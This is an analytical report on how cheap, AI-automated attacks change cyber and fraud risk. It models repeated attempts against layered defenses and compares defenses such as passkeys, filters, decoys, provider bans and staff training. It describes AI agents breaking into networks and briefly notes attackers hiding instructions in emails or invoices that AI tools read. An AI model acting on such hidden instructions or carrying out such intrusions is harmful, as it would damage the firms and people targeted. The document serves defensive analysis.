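Many victims never report the crime, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that nobody knows how many. Some are ashamed, and others don't yet know they are victims, as was the case for most of the investors the FBI warned. People who lose $40 have little reason to fill in a federal complaint form, so FBI data are probably weakest on the small thefts that automation would multiply.

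UK bank records should include more of those small losses, because victims have to contact their bank to get a refund. But UK Finance counts a case only if somebody loses money, so attempts could increase tenfold without changing its figures if people ignored the extra ones or banks stopped them. UK Finance also counts each affected card or account separately, so one person with two affected cards appears as two cases.

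AI's share is even harder to measure. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 complaints that included AI-related information (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The FBI's comparison of complaints from people aged 60 and over has no AI figures for earlier years, so it's too early to identify a trend from these numbers.

Investment complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for the rest. Low-cost mass automation would produce the opposite pattern, with smaller average losses in the complaints that mentioned AI. But victims can report only the AI they notice, such as a fake video of a celebrity, and fraudsters may put more effort into videos when larger sums are at stake. A victim who exchanged text messages with a model for two months would probably describe the scammer as a person.

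The true share of investment scams that used AI is almost certainly much higher than the 6% of complaints that mentioned it. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal groups in Southeast Asia, where Gressel and colleagues found that scam workers use ChatGPT every day. But even an accurate count of scams that used AI would include those in which a worker only used it to translate messages. To find out how many conversations ran without a person, investigators would need access to the gangs' chat systems and staff records.

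## Repeated attempts against layered defenses: the arithmetic

When attempts take less effort, targets face more of them, but as with port scanning, more attempts do not always mean more danger. Suppose 1 machine in 1,000 has a certain weakness. A million identical probes of one machine have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of getting in as a single probe, because the machine either has the weakness or does not. If each attempt instead tries something different and has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting in within 1,000 attempts and is practically certain to get in within a million.

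Most automated attacks are repetitive. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) reports that the WannaCry worm still turns up every day among automated attacks that "pick off the lowest hanging fruit". Identical requests do have a cumulative effect in attacks that try to overwhelm a website with traffic.

### Lohn's formula

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2026), by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), models repeated attempts against a target with n layers of defense, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. Each layer fails against a given attempt with probability p, and an attempt succeeds only if every layer fails. The attempts are independent, meaning that the failure of one has little bearing on whether the next will fail.

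One attempt gets through all n layers with probability pⁿ, so it fails with probability 1 − pⁿ. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

In Lohn's example, each layer fails 43% of the time, which makes it a poor defense by itself. Ten such layers let through only about 1 attempt in 4,600, so five attempts have roughly a 0.1% chance of breaking in. Out of a million attempts, more than 200 would get through.

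When L is small, it is approximately N × pⁿ, so each additional layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by 1/p, or about 2.3 in this example. Keeping L at 0.1% takes 25 layers against a million attempts and 41 against a trillion. For a million attempts, the defender could also keep ten layers and strengthen them until each fails 13% of the time instead of 43%.

Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defenses can offset exponential growth in the number of independent attempts. The model treats all layers as equally strong, which overstates an attacker's chances when layers differ in strength but have the same average failure rate. Two layers that each fail half the time let through 25% of attempts, while one that fails 10% of the time and one that fails 90% of the time together let through only 9%.

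### Attackers who learn, and defenders who notice

In the first formula, an attacker gains nothing from experience and runs no risk of discovery. In a second version, a layer stays broken once breached, so the attacker can work through the layers one at a time. But the defender may detect any attempt, and if that happens, the defender removes the attacker and repairs every broken layer.

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each layer takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. On average, an attacker fails 19 times per layer before succeeding, or 285 times in all. The chance of going unnoticed 285 times in a row is 0.95²⁸⁵, about 1 in 2.2 million. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one gets through undetected is about 4.4%.

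That figure is much too low, because it assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts, when some need fewer. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and about a 5% chance of getting the attacker caught, so which happens first is roughly a coin toss. An attacker who has to win 15 coin tosses in a row has about a 1 in 33,000 chance of succeeding, so 100,000 attackers would produce about three successes.

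More exactly, if d is the chance of detecting a failed attempt, an attacker's chance of breaking a layer before being caught is p/(p + d(1 − p)), or 51% here. Raising this to the 15th power and multiplying by the number of attackers gives between four and five successful attackers. The table compares the two calculations and shows the effect of doubling each part of the defense.

| Defense against 100,000 attackers | Chance of a break-in, Lohn's formula | Chance of a break-in, allowing for luck |
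|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 20 attempts per layer, 5% detection | 4.4% | 99% |
| The same with 30 layers | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same with 40 attempts per layer | about 1 in 100 million | 0.9% |
| The same with 10% detection | about 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |

Lohn's general conclusion still holds after this correction. Every added layer stops about half of the remaining attackers, so a defender can offset a doubling of attackers with about one more layer. But in the example, 15 layers are not enough, while 22 would bring the chance of a break-in back to about 4%. Doubling any one part of the defense also helps far less than it does under the original formula.

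The model also ignores the benefit to everyone when a defender catches one attacker and patches the flaw, which makes it too pessimistic. It assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, which may be too optimistic if thousands of them use the same software.

An attacker's speed can matter more than the number of attempts. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, distinguishes layers meant to stop attackers from layers meant to delay them until someone notices. Suppose a defender takes as long on average to notice an attacker as the attacker takes to get past one layer. The attacker then passes 20 layers unnoticed with probability e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders do not, the probability rises to e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Doubling attackers' speed raises their chance of getting through unnoticed about as much as making 22,000 times as many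 attempts. If both sides speed up equally, each attempt is no more likely to succeed, though attackers can make more of them.

The first version of Lohn's paper, Lohn (2025), reached the same conclusion before security companies had reported large intrusions by AI agents. But in December 2025, after Anthropic reported one, Lohn warned in an op-ed that layered defense could break down against adaptive attackers operating at large scale, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). Both views can be right, because in the formulas, layers protect a target only if there are enough of them and they fail independently.

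### Layers that fail together

Layers often share a weakness. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The firewalls' login pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, so the attacker did not need a software flaw. The firewalls also stored passwords for the networks behind them and maps of those networks, which gave the attacker the means to get past the next layer.

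Suppose two layers each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, 1 attempt in 100 gets through both. If instead half of the attempts that pass the first layer also pass the second, 1 in 20 gets through both, and an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 99% chance of getting through at least once.

Adding layers does not help against a weakness they all share. Suppose 1 attempt in 100,000 finds an administrator's password that opens everything. A million independent attempts would find it about ten times, whether the target has 25 layers or 250. In Lohn's formula, n counts only the layers an attacker has to defeat separately, so the number of products a company has bought is a poor guide to n.

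### Targets with few layers

Most small firms and individuals have far fewer than 15 separate layers. The table shows the chance of at least one break-in when each layer fails 10% of the time, a much lower failure rate than the 43% in Lohn's first example.

| Layers | 1 attempt | 100 independent attempts | 10,000 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10% | over 99.9% |
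| 4 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |

A firm with two layers is fairly safe from a single attempt, but there is about a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts will succeed. With one independent attempt a day, the chance of a break-in would reach 50% after ten weeks and 97% after a year. Two more layers of the same quality would cut the yearly risk to under 4%, which supports Lohn's point about modest additions. The hard part is finding two more layers that do not share the old ones' weaknesses.

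People who receive deceptive messages may also have few layers protecting them. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to over 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organization over eight months. According to SC Magazine UK's *Research*, 56% of employees clicked a bad link at least once and more than a quarter clicked at least twice. A click rate of about 8% per email would be enough for 56% of people to click at least once in ten emails.

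If everyone had been equally likely to click, only about 18% would have clicked twice or more. The real share was higher because some people are easier to fool than others. Over repeated attempts, most of the staff clicked at least once, but the same people were also caught repeatedly.

### One target and a whole population

Lohn's formula gives the risk to one target. If a million firms each face a 0.1% risk, which may sound small to any one owner, about 1,000 of them suffer a break-in. An attacker who only wants money can try every firm and profit from the ones it breaks into, while one who needs a particular secret has to beat the defenses of the firm that holds it.

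The attacker in the AWS case behaved this way, moving on to easier targets when defenses were strong. Notes left on an exposed server recorded repeated failures against patched systems. The campaign still succeeded because enough of the world's firewalls had weak passwords.

A hypothetical population of a million firms shows which firms get breached as the number of attempts grows. The attempts are independent, and each firm has a fixed chance of being breached by any one of them.

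| Group | Chance per attempt | Firms broken into after 1 attempt each | After 10 attempts each | After 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 weakest firms | 10% | 1,000 | 6,500 | 10,000 |
| 90,000 in the middle | 1% | 900 | 8,600 | 57,000 |
| 900,000 strongest firms | 0.01% | 90 | 900 | 9,000 |
| All firms | 0.2% on average | 1,990 | 16,000 | 76,000 |

With one attempt per firm, the weakest 1% of firms suffer half of the break-ins. After a hundred attempts per firm, attackers have broken into nearly all of that 1%, but most of the victims now come from the middle group, which was fairly safe when each firm faced only one attempt.

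The total also grows more slowly than the average suggests. If all million firms had the average risk of 0.2% per attempt, a hundred attempts on each would succeed against about 180,000 firms instead of 76,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the same pattern in language models' attempts at mathematics problems. The chance that every attempt at one problem fails shrinks exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many problems improves much more slowly if a few are extremely hard. A study of many different targets can therefore make repeated attempts look nearly useless even when they remain very dangerous to a particular firm.

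### How independent are agents' attempts?

The calculations above assume independent attempts, but many attackers run the same few models. A simple measure of independence is the chance that a second attempt succeeds after a first has failed, divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds in general. This ratio is 0 for identical attempts and 1 for independent ones, and it can exceed 1 if attackers learn from failure.

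*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, in which an agent received the patches for 100 known Linux flaws and had to work out how to trigger each flaw. It triggered 56 in the first run and 52 in the second, but only 63 different flaws across the two. If every flaw had been equally hard and the runs independent, the total would have been about 79. Of the 44 flaws the agent failed to trigger in the first run, it triggered only 7 in the second. That is a success rate of 16%, about 0.3 times the 52% rate for the whole second run. A third run added one more flaw, and further runs added none.

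Switching models between attempts helps somewhat. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on finding 95 known flaws in source code. Four passes by the best model found 65 flaws, while one pass each by four different models found 68 on average. Every model found the same 21 flaws at least once, and no model found 11 of the others in any of the forty passes. The researchers told the models which files to examine. They work for AISLE, which sells such analysis and had discovered the flaws.

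Repetition still helped in that study, since a single pass found only about two-thirds of what four passes by the same model found. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) likewise reports that ten identical runs on one program together found four of five real flaws, whereas a typical run found one. But in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the known flaws that models found turned up in all five identical scans. Repeated attempts by one model are therefore only partly independent, to a degree that depends on the task.

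All four studies covered only work on software flaws, which is one part of an intrusion, so the ratio for whole attacks could be quite different. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tested whole attacks by running four older models 100 times each against a decoy with three weak services. GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences, compared with 48 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Yet Gemini got into all three services in 85 runs, and GPT-4o-mini in only 56. The decoy had the same weaknesses every time, so a new sequence did not mean a new way in. Defenders who judge how independent attacks are by counting the ones that look different will overestimate their independence.

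Better models may also make attempts more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Linux developers have seen a similar overlap among people who look for flaws. One of them, Willy Tarreau, says that duplicate reports now arrive daily, which had never happened before (quoted in Willison, 2026). Linus Torvalds, the project's founder, complains of "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*).

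This overlap protects a target only if the common models can't find a weakness in it. A thousand attackers using one model may all fail against the same firm, but if the model can find a way in, any of them can use it. A new model could also give all of them new abilities at once. A firm that had survived thousands of attempts made with the old model would then have little evidence that it could survive the new one.

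### What researchers would have to measure

Researchers would need to attack each of many realistic networks many times, first with one model and then with several, and record which weakness each success used. Existing tests mostly include either many networks or repeated attempts, but not both. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 1,148 test networks, but each model made only one attempt under each condition, so the results cannot show whether a second attempt would have gone differently. AISI made repeated attempts, but on only a few networks.

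Ten attempts per network would be too few to rule out a serious risk. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a model with no successes in a test may still have some chance of succeeding. An agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt would have a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred independent attempts.

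The tests would also have to measure how often defenders detect an attempt, because Lohn's second model depends on that rate. AISI's published success rates cannot be used to estimate it, because agents on its undefended networks face no penalty for triggering alerts.

Twenty attempts on each of 50 networks would cost about $168,000 in model fees if each attempt cost as much as the strongest model's runs on Zero Energy, and about $1,200 if each cost as much as the cheapest open-weight model's runs on The Last Ones. Building 50 networks with realistic defenses and staffing them with people who respond to alerts would probably cost far more.

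## Which defenses keep pace as attacks multiply

A defense can keep pace with attacks only if its cost grows slowly with the number of attempts. An attacker can now send a firm a thousand different, well-written phishing emails for about $30. If an employee spends five minutes checking each one, at $50 an hour, the checking costs the firm more than $4,000. A login system that doesn't work on fake websites costs the firm the same whether a thousand emails arrive or a million.

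A defense also has to stop a large share of attacks. If attempts are independent and few succeed, stopping half the attempts offsets a doubling in their number, and stopping 99% offsets a hundredfold rise.

### Logins that nobody can give away

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's phone or computer creates the pair, sends the public key to the website and keeps the private key. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. The device ties each passkey to the site's real web address and will not use it to sign a challenge from a look-alike site. Users never see the private key, so they cannot type it into a fake page or read it out to a caller.

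A passkey defeats every phishing email that leads to a fake login page in the same way, whatever the email says. Varying the message therefore helps an attacker no more than probing a patched machine again for the same flaw.

In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) reviewed known attacks on passkeys and tested two themselves. Every attack that defeated the passkey itself required the attacker to have access to the victim's device, usually through malware, or to be physically nearby. Both take a lot of work for each victim. But many sites still accept the old password, so an attacker can get around the passkey more easily by stealing the password with a fake page.

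Passwords remain common even where passkeys are available. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkey standard, reports in *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) that at the large companies it covers, 93% of accounts could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of logins used one. A year later, passkey logins had doubled in data from the password manager Dashlane, but *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) still described widespread adoption as slow.

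Passkey adoption is less advanced in workplaces. The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,400 decision-makers in ten countries. Although 68% said their organizations were using, introducing or testing passkeys, 57% said employees still signed in mainly with a method that a fake site can capture, such as a password and a texted code. Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* reported a different survey, in which only 13% of organizations had introduced passkeys at scale.

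Smaller websites are less likely to offer passkeys. In *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026) checked 100,000 popular sites and found passkey support on 9,397, usually alongside passwords. The share was 20% among the top 100 sites and 6.9% among sites ranked between 50,000 and 100,000. The real shares are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers could not reach about a fifth of the sites, and some sites have no login.

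Attackers have also begun to target passkey setup. *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* (Jadhav, 2026) describes attackers who sent people false requests to set up a passkey, then tricked them into approving access for the attacker. Account recovery carries a similar risk. Among organizations that were confident they could restore access after an employee lost a passkey, 40% gave vouching by a manager or colleague as one reason, and a cloned voice could defeat that check. But people set up and recover passkeys much less often than they log in, so a firm can check those requests carefully.

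Older forms of multifactor login, which ask for a code or an approval as well as a password, also help a great deal. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) reports that multifactor login can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. That would offset a hundredfold rise in attempts if the mix of attacks stayed the same. But a fake site can capture a one-time code as well as a password, and if agents run more attacks of that kind, a larger share will get through.

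Attackers have a financial reason to keep trying. The UK's fraud-reporting service found that criminals' revenue from account takeovers rose by 417% in a year (Muncaster, 2026, *Police Urge Passkey Use After Surge in Cybercrime Profits*).

### Safe settings, updates and fewer open doors

Safe default settings protect people who never change a setting. If a manufacturer gives each camera a different password, none of its cameras will have the weakness that Mirai relied on.

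Automatic updates do the same for flaws that already have a patch, by shortening the time in which attempts can work. If a firm faces one attempt a day against a newly announced flaw and takes 30 days to install the patch, it faces 30 attempts while vulnerable. If attempts rise to ten a day, it faces 300, and would have to install the patch within three days to keep the total at 30. An automatic update that arrives within a day would leave at most ten.

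A firm can also take services off the internet so that attackers' agents cannot reach them. The attacker in the AWS case got into more than 600 firewalls because anyone on the internet could reach their login pages. In December 2026, the FBI advised organizations to expose as few systems as possible, allow access to administrative controls only from trusted networks, and list every application that faces the internet, including supplier portals and old services that different departments had set up. Forgotten systems are more dangerous when attackers can search for them at almost no cost.

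Agents also change which weaknesses a firm should fix first. They can combine several small mistakes into a route to something valuable, so the FBI recommends closing the gaps that lead to critical systems instead of fixing weaknesses in order of severity. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) likewise says that the most serious security failures usually come from combinations of weaknesses rather than one missing protection.

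The evidence for these measures comes mostly from past outbreaks and incident reports, since nobody has run a large randomized trial of default settings. But the measures work in a simple way, and their cost depends on the number of systems rather than the number of attacks.

### Filters that share what they learn

An email filter can use reports from a few people to protect many others. Suppose a filter needs 20 reports to recognize a phishing email, and 1 recipient in 100 reports it. If an attacker sends the same email to a million people, about 2,000 receive it before the filter starts blocking it for the other 998,000. But if an agent writes a different email to each person, a filter that only checks for identical text can't use a report of one email to block the others.

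The healthcare study by Ho and colleagues shows by accident how well filters work on repeated messages. The hospital had to exempt the simulated phishing emails from its mail filter, but in two of the eight months it set up the exemption incorrectly for one group of roughly 1,000 employees. The filter quarantined nearly all the simulated phishing emails sent to that group. These emails were easy to catch, however, because thousands of people got the same text.

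However much their wording varies, messages come from some account, and many link to a site the attacker controls. Filters can block those accounts and links, which costs the attacker money. When researchers priced the spam business in 2010, a new web address cost up to a dollar. If a one-dollar address works for 1,000 emails before filters block it, it adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each. If filters block it after ten emails, it adds ten cents to each, more than three times the cost of having a model research and write the email.

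Quick removal of fake websites works the same way. It doesn't help people who have already entered a password, but it shortens the life of each site, which raises the attacker's cost per victim. Slow removal achieves little, because attackers can replace a site cheaply.

Filters work worst against attacks that use legitimate accounts or services. A fraudster who has taken over a supplier's email account sends messages from the supplier's real address, and those messages may not contain a link. Filters also have little to scan in a romance scam once the conversation has moved to a private messaging app.

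Blocklists, shared lists of internet addresses to block, go out of date. In its December notice, the FBI listed about 100 addresses that attackers had used but advised organizations to investigate each one before blocking it. Many attackers rent their machines from cloud companies, which may later assign the same address to an innocent customer. An old entry can therefore block legitimate traffic after the attacker has moved on.

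Caller authentication makes it harder for a scammer to pose as a particular bank by displaying its phone number. In the system that US phone companies use, the company where a call begins signs it to confirm that the caller may use the displayed number, and the receiving company checks the signature. The check is automatic and doesn't depend on what the caller says, so a more convincing voice doesn't weaken it. But it verifies only the number, so a scammer who rents one legitimately can pass. Signatures can also get lost when calls cross older telephone networks.

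### Responding before a person can look

Some ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours, so a firm whose only security specialist reviews alerts each morning would often be too late. The FBI therefore advises organizations to automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, then have staff review what happened. Many are not ready to do this. In one sector in the survey reported by Biometric Update, one in five organizations still revoked credentials by hand.

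The main drawback of automatic response is false alarms. Suppose a firm's software checks 10,000 logins a day and wrongly locks out the user in 1 of every 1,000, or ten a day. If each lockout wastes 15 minutes of work at $50 an hour, the firm loses $125 a day. If a real intrusion happens once a month, the software locks out about 300 innocent users for every intruder.

The number of false alarms depends on the amount of ordinary activity, not the number of attacks. If intrusions became ten times as common, the firm would still have ten false lockouts a day, but only about 30 for each intruder. More attacks therefore make automatic response more worthwhile, unless attackers learn to trigger lockouts to disrupt the firm.

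Some defensive mistakes do much more harm than a lockout. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI helps attackers more for this reason. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders act on the systems they are trying to protect, and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from working. Attackers' work is also easier to automate because they know when they have succeeded, while defenders often can't tell whether an action prevented anything.

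Chismon suggests judging each automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Logging out one user scores well because it affects one person and takes a minute to undo. Shutting down a hospital's patient records scores badly on almost every count. A sensible firm would automate the logout and leave the shutdown to a person.

Credentials that expire quickly reduce the need to detect theft. Software often uses permanent passwords or tokens to connect to other software, and the FBI recommends replacing them with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task. If a stolen token expires after an hour, it stops working then even if nobody has noticed the theft.

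Chismon does not think organizations can rely on AI agents for defense yet. The UK is nevertheless spending £60 million on the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. In its annual report, the NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as normal behavior, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But many small firms have systems that nobody monitors, so they have little of this advantage.

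### When discovery outruns repair

AI can also find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. One fix in a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, however many attacks follow. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, seven teams' AI systems found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing, according to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025).

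By autumn 2026, the effect was visible in ordinary software. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in early November that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in single updates. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. In a UK government trial, AI found hundreds of potential security issues in government systems, some of them critical.

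Finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it and owners install the fix. A firm that can test and install 50 patches a month keeps up if it receives 40. If AI raises the monthly total to 100, the firm's backlog grows by 50 a month, leaving 600 known flaws unpatched after a year. NCSC's *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* warns organizations to prepare for such an increase.

The backlog is dangerous because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In the Linux experiment described earlier, an agent did this for more than 60 of 100 flaws. AI-assisted repair may therefore make the internet safer for people who update automatically, while increasing the risk to those who take months to install patches.

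Finding more flaws with AI can even leave an organization worse off if it has no process for handling them, according to NCSC guidance described in Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. The guidance considers installing known patches and controlling access more important for most organizations than searching for unknown flaws. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* adds that organizations need to filter out false reports and should fix the cause of a whole class of flaws where they can. Fixing the cause removes the need for many future patches.

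The length of the dangerous period depends on the owners who are slowest to patch. In an article summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan suggest there may be "a few years of constant hacks" while software companies catch up, because some technologies will get patches sooner than others. When Horne spoke, officials had not yet seen exploitation of vulnerabilities rise along with their discovery. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though it said they mostly used familiar weaknesses.

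### Decoys that use up an attacker's effort

A decoy can protect a real system as well as observe attacks. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model read a web application's code and plan false pages and credentials that ordinary visitors had no reason to use. When the system identified a visitor as an attacker from its behavior, it sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, where the attacker could break in without reaching anything real.

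The researchers tested this on applications with known critical flaws, with one attack on each application in each condition.

| Attacker | Applications | Real break-ins without decoys | Real break-ins with decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX with a DeepSeek model | the same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX with a DeepSeek model | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

The last row is the most convincing, because the researchers had designed the decoys around Claude and the first 40 applications. But the zeros come from small samples, and nine of the 40 ARTEX runs with decoys were not valid. ARTEX could break into 30 of the applications that had a valid run with decoys when the decoys were absent. With decoys, its true success rate on those 30 might be as high as 11.6%, which would still offset more than an eightfold rise in attempts.

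Planning the decoys cost a little over $2 per application, and the basic version used no language model during an attack. The decoys also wasted attackers' time. The system delayed each deceptive answer by a few seconds, and ARTEX reported a false secret as real in 30 tasks, a quarter of those with decoys. In 20 of the 30, it had not broken into anything, not even the copy. An operator has to spend time checking such reports, and the cost of that time does not fall with the price of models.

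Decoys have worked less well in other designs. Roh and colleagues cite one that left the real weakness reachable and reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. Their own system was tested with every request attributed to the right visitor, which wouldn't be possible on the internet. A real attacker could return under a new identity and be treated as an unknown visitor again. A small firm may also be unable to maintain the isolated copy. And agents may get better at recognizing decoys, as they did in the earlier test that gave them specific clues.

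### What model providers can block

A company that hosts a model can check requests, refuse harmful ones and ban the customers who send them. Automated checks cost little per request, and a pattern the company finds in one account can help it catch others. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts show that such controls catch attackers. But a banned attacker can open another account or buy illegally resold access, so a ban adds cost and delay more often than it ends an attack.

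Providers have no such control over open-weight models. A ban by Anthropic or OpenAI would not have affected the cheap DeepSeek models most common among ARTEX users. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that most current AI systems, not only the most advanced ones, can carry out attacks automatically.

Provider controls are most useful for the abilities that only the strongest hosted models have. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated in July, controls on a new model give defenders about that long to use it to find flaws before most criminals can. But this head start does little for an owner who takes a year to install the resulting patches.

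### Defenses that depend on people's attention

Many organizations rely on training to make staff suspicious of phishing. The study by Ho and colleagues is the best test of such training because it randomly assigned employees of UC San Diego Health to one of four kinds of training or to none. When employees clicked on a simulated phishing email, the training groups saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and the control group saw an error page.

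Training made very little difference. On average across the ten emails, untrained employees clicked 13.8% of the time and trained ones 12.0%. A 14% increase in the number of phishing emails would cancel that benefit. Employees also took a separate annual security course, and those who had finished it recently did no better than those who had taken it long before.

The story in the email affected click rates much more than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An attacker whose agent tries several stories and keeps the best one could therefore raise click rates far more than training lowers them.

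Part of the problem is that this kind of training reaches few people. Employees saw it only after clicking, and in a typical exercise about 90% did not click. More than half of training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and people formally completed fewer than a quarter. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

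Other studies are more favorable to training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that continuous training cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months, though its methods did not fully rule out other explanations. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment with 355 people at a university, in which mindfulness training worked better than teaching rules. Better training may well achieve more than the hospital's did, but even a 52% reduction would offset only about a doubling of attempts.

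UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* recommends putting effort into technology rather than training. The researchers expect a better return from two-factor login and from password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site. Training could still be worthwhile if it taught staff to report suspicious emails quickly, because each report can improve a filter that protects everyone else.

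Manual review has a worse cost problem than training. At five minutes per message, a firm spends about $15,000 a year to check ten suspicious messages a day, and would spend $1.5 million to check 1,000 a day. If the budget stays fixed, reviewers have to give each message less time or leave most messages unread.

Firms make better use of employees' attention by having them check actions instead of messages. A firm that receives 1,000 suspicious emails a day may make only 20 payments, and an employee can confirm each change of bank details by calling a number the firm already has. That work grows with the firm's business, not with the number of attacks. The FBI similarly advises that AI tools that read emails or invoices from outside should not be able to make payments or change records until a person approves, because attackers can hide instructions in such documents.

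### Who is left exposed

Large technology companies can protect nearly everything they own. Microsoft reports 99.97% coverage for phishing-resistant login in its own environment. But the FIDO Alliance's workplace survey left out small firms, covering only organizations with at least 500 employees. A small firm can get some of the same protection by renting email and other software from a large provider, which handles the updates and filtering. It still has to look after its own firewall, cameras and computers, often without anyone trained to do so. It may also have nobody available on weekends to restore access for someone locked out by mistake.

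Old equipment is harder to protect because its manufacturer may no longer issue updates. A new flaw then helps attackers, while the owner has no update to install and can only replace the equipment or disconnect it from the internet. Old systems also delay the switch to more secure logins. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, the most common barrier to adopting passkeys was compatibility with old systems, which 38% of organizations named. Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", including the decision to keep such systems running. The UK government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by their insecure products. Liability would give manufacturers more reason to prevent flaws that their customers can't fix.

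People who answer the phone at home benefit least from these defenses. A passkey does not help when the account's owner logs in and sends the money. Once a caller has persuaded someone, protection depends mostly on the bank's payment checks and delays. Before that, the most reliable habit is to hang up and call back on a number from a bank card or an old bill, which takes a few minutes and works even if the voice is a perfect imitation. But it protects only people who remember to do it while a caller is frightening or hurrying them, and it does not help against a scammer the victim already considers a friend.

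| Defense | How its cost grows with attempts | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkeys | Hardly at all | Attacks on the passkey itself need access to the device or physical closeness | Passwords that remain in use, setup and recovery |
| Safe defaults, automatic updates, fewer exposed services | Hardly at all; grows with the number of systems | Past worms and intrusions, but no large trials | Old equipment and forgotten systems |
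| Email filters, blocklists and site takedowns | Slowly, because users share the cost | A hospital's filter caught nearly all of two batches of test emails | Varied messages from legitimate accounts |
| Caller authentication | Slowly, because checks are automatic | Sound in principle for forged numbers; effect on fraud unclear | Scammers with legitimate numbers, older networks |
| Automatic containment | Slowly; false alarms grow with ordinary activity | Official advice based on the speed of recent attacks | Mistakes that stop important systems |
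| AI-assisted repair | Hardly at all; grows with the number of flaws | More than 1,000 Linux kernel flaws patched in a month | Owners who install patches late or never |
| Decoys | Slowly, and they also waste attackers' time | Break-ins fell from 15 of 20 to none in one test | Attackers who change identity, upkeep |
| Controls by model providers | Slowly, because checks are mostly automatic | Hundreds of banned accounts | Open-weight models and resold access |
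| Staff training | Little, but more attempts soon cancel the benefit | Clicks fell from 13.8% to 12.0% in a large randomized study | Persuasive stories, little engagement |
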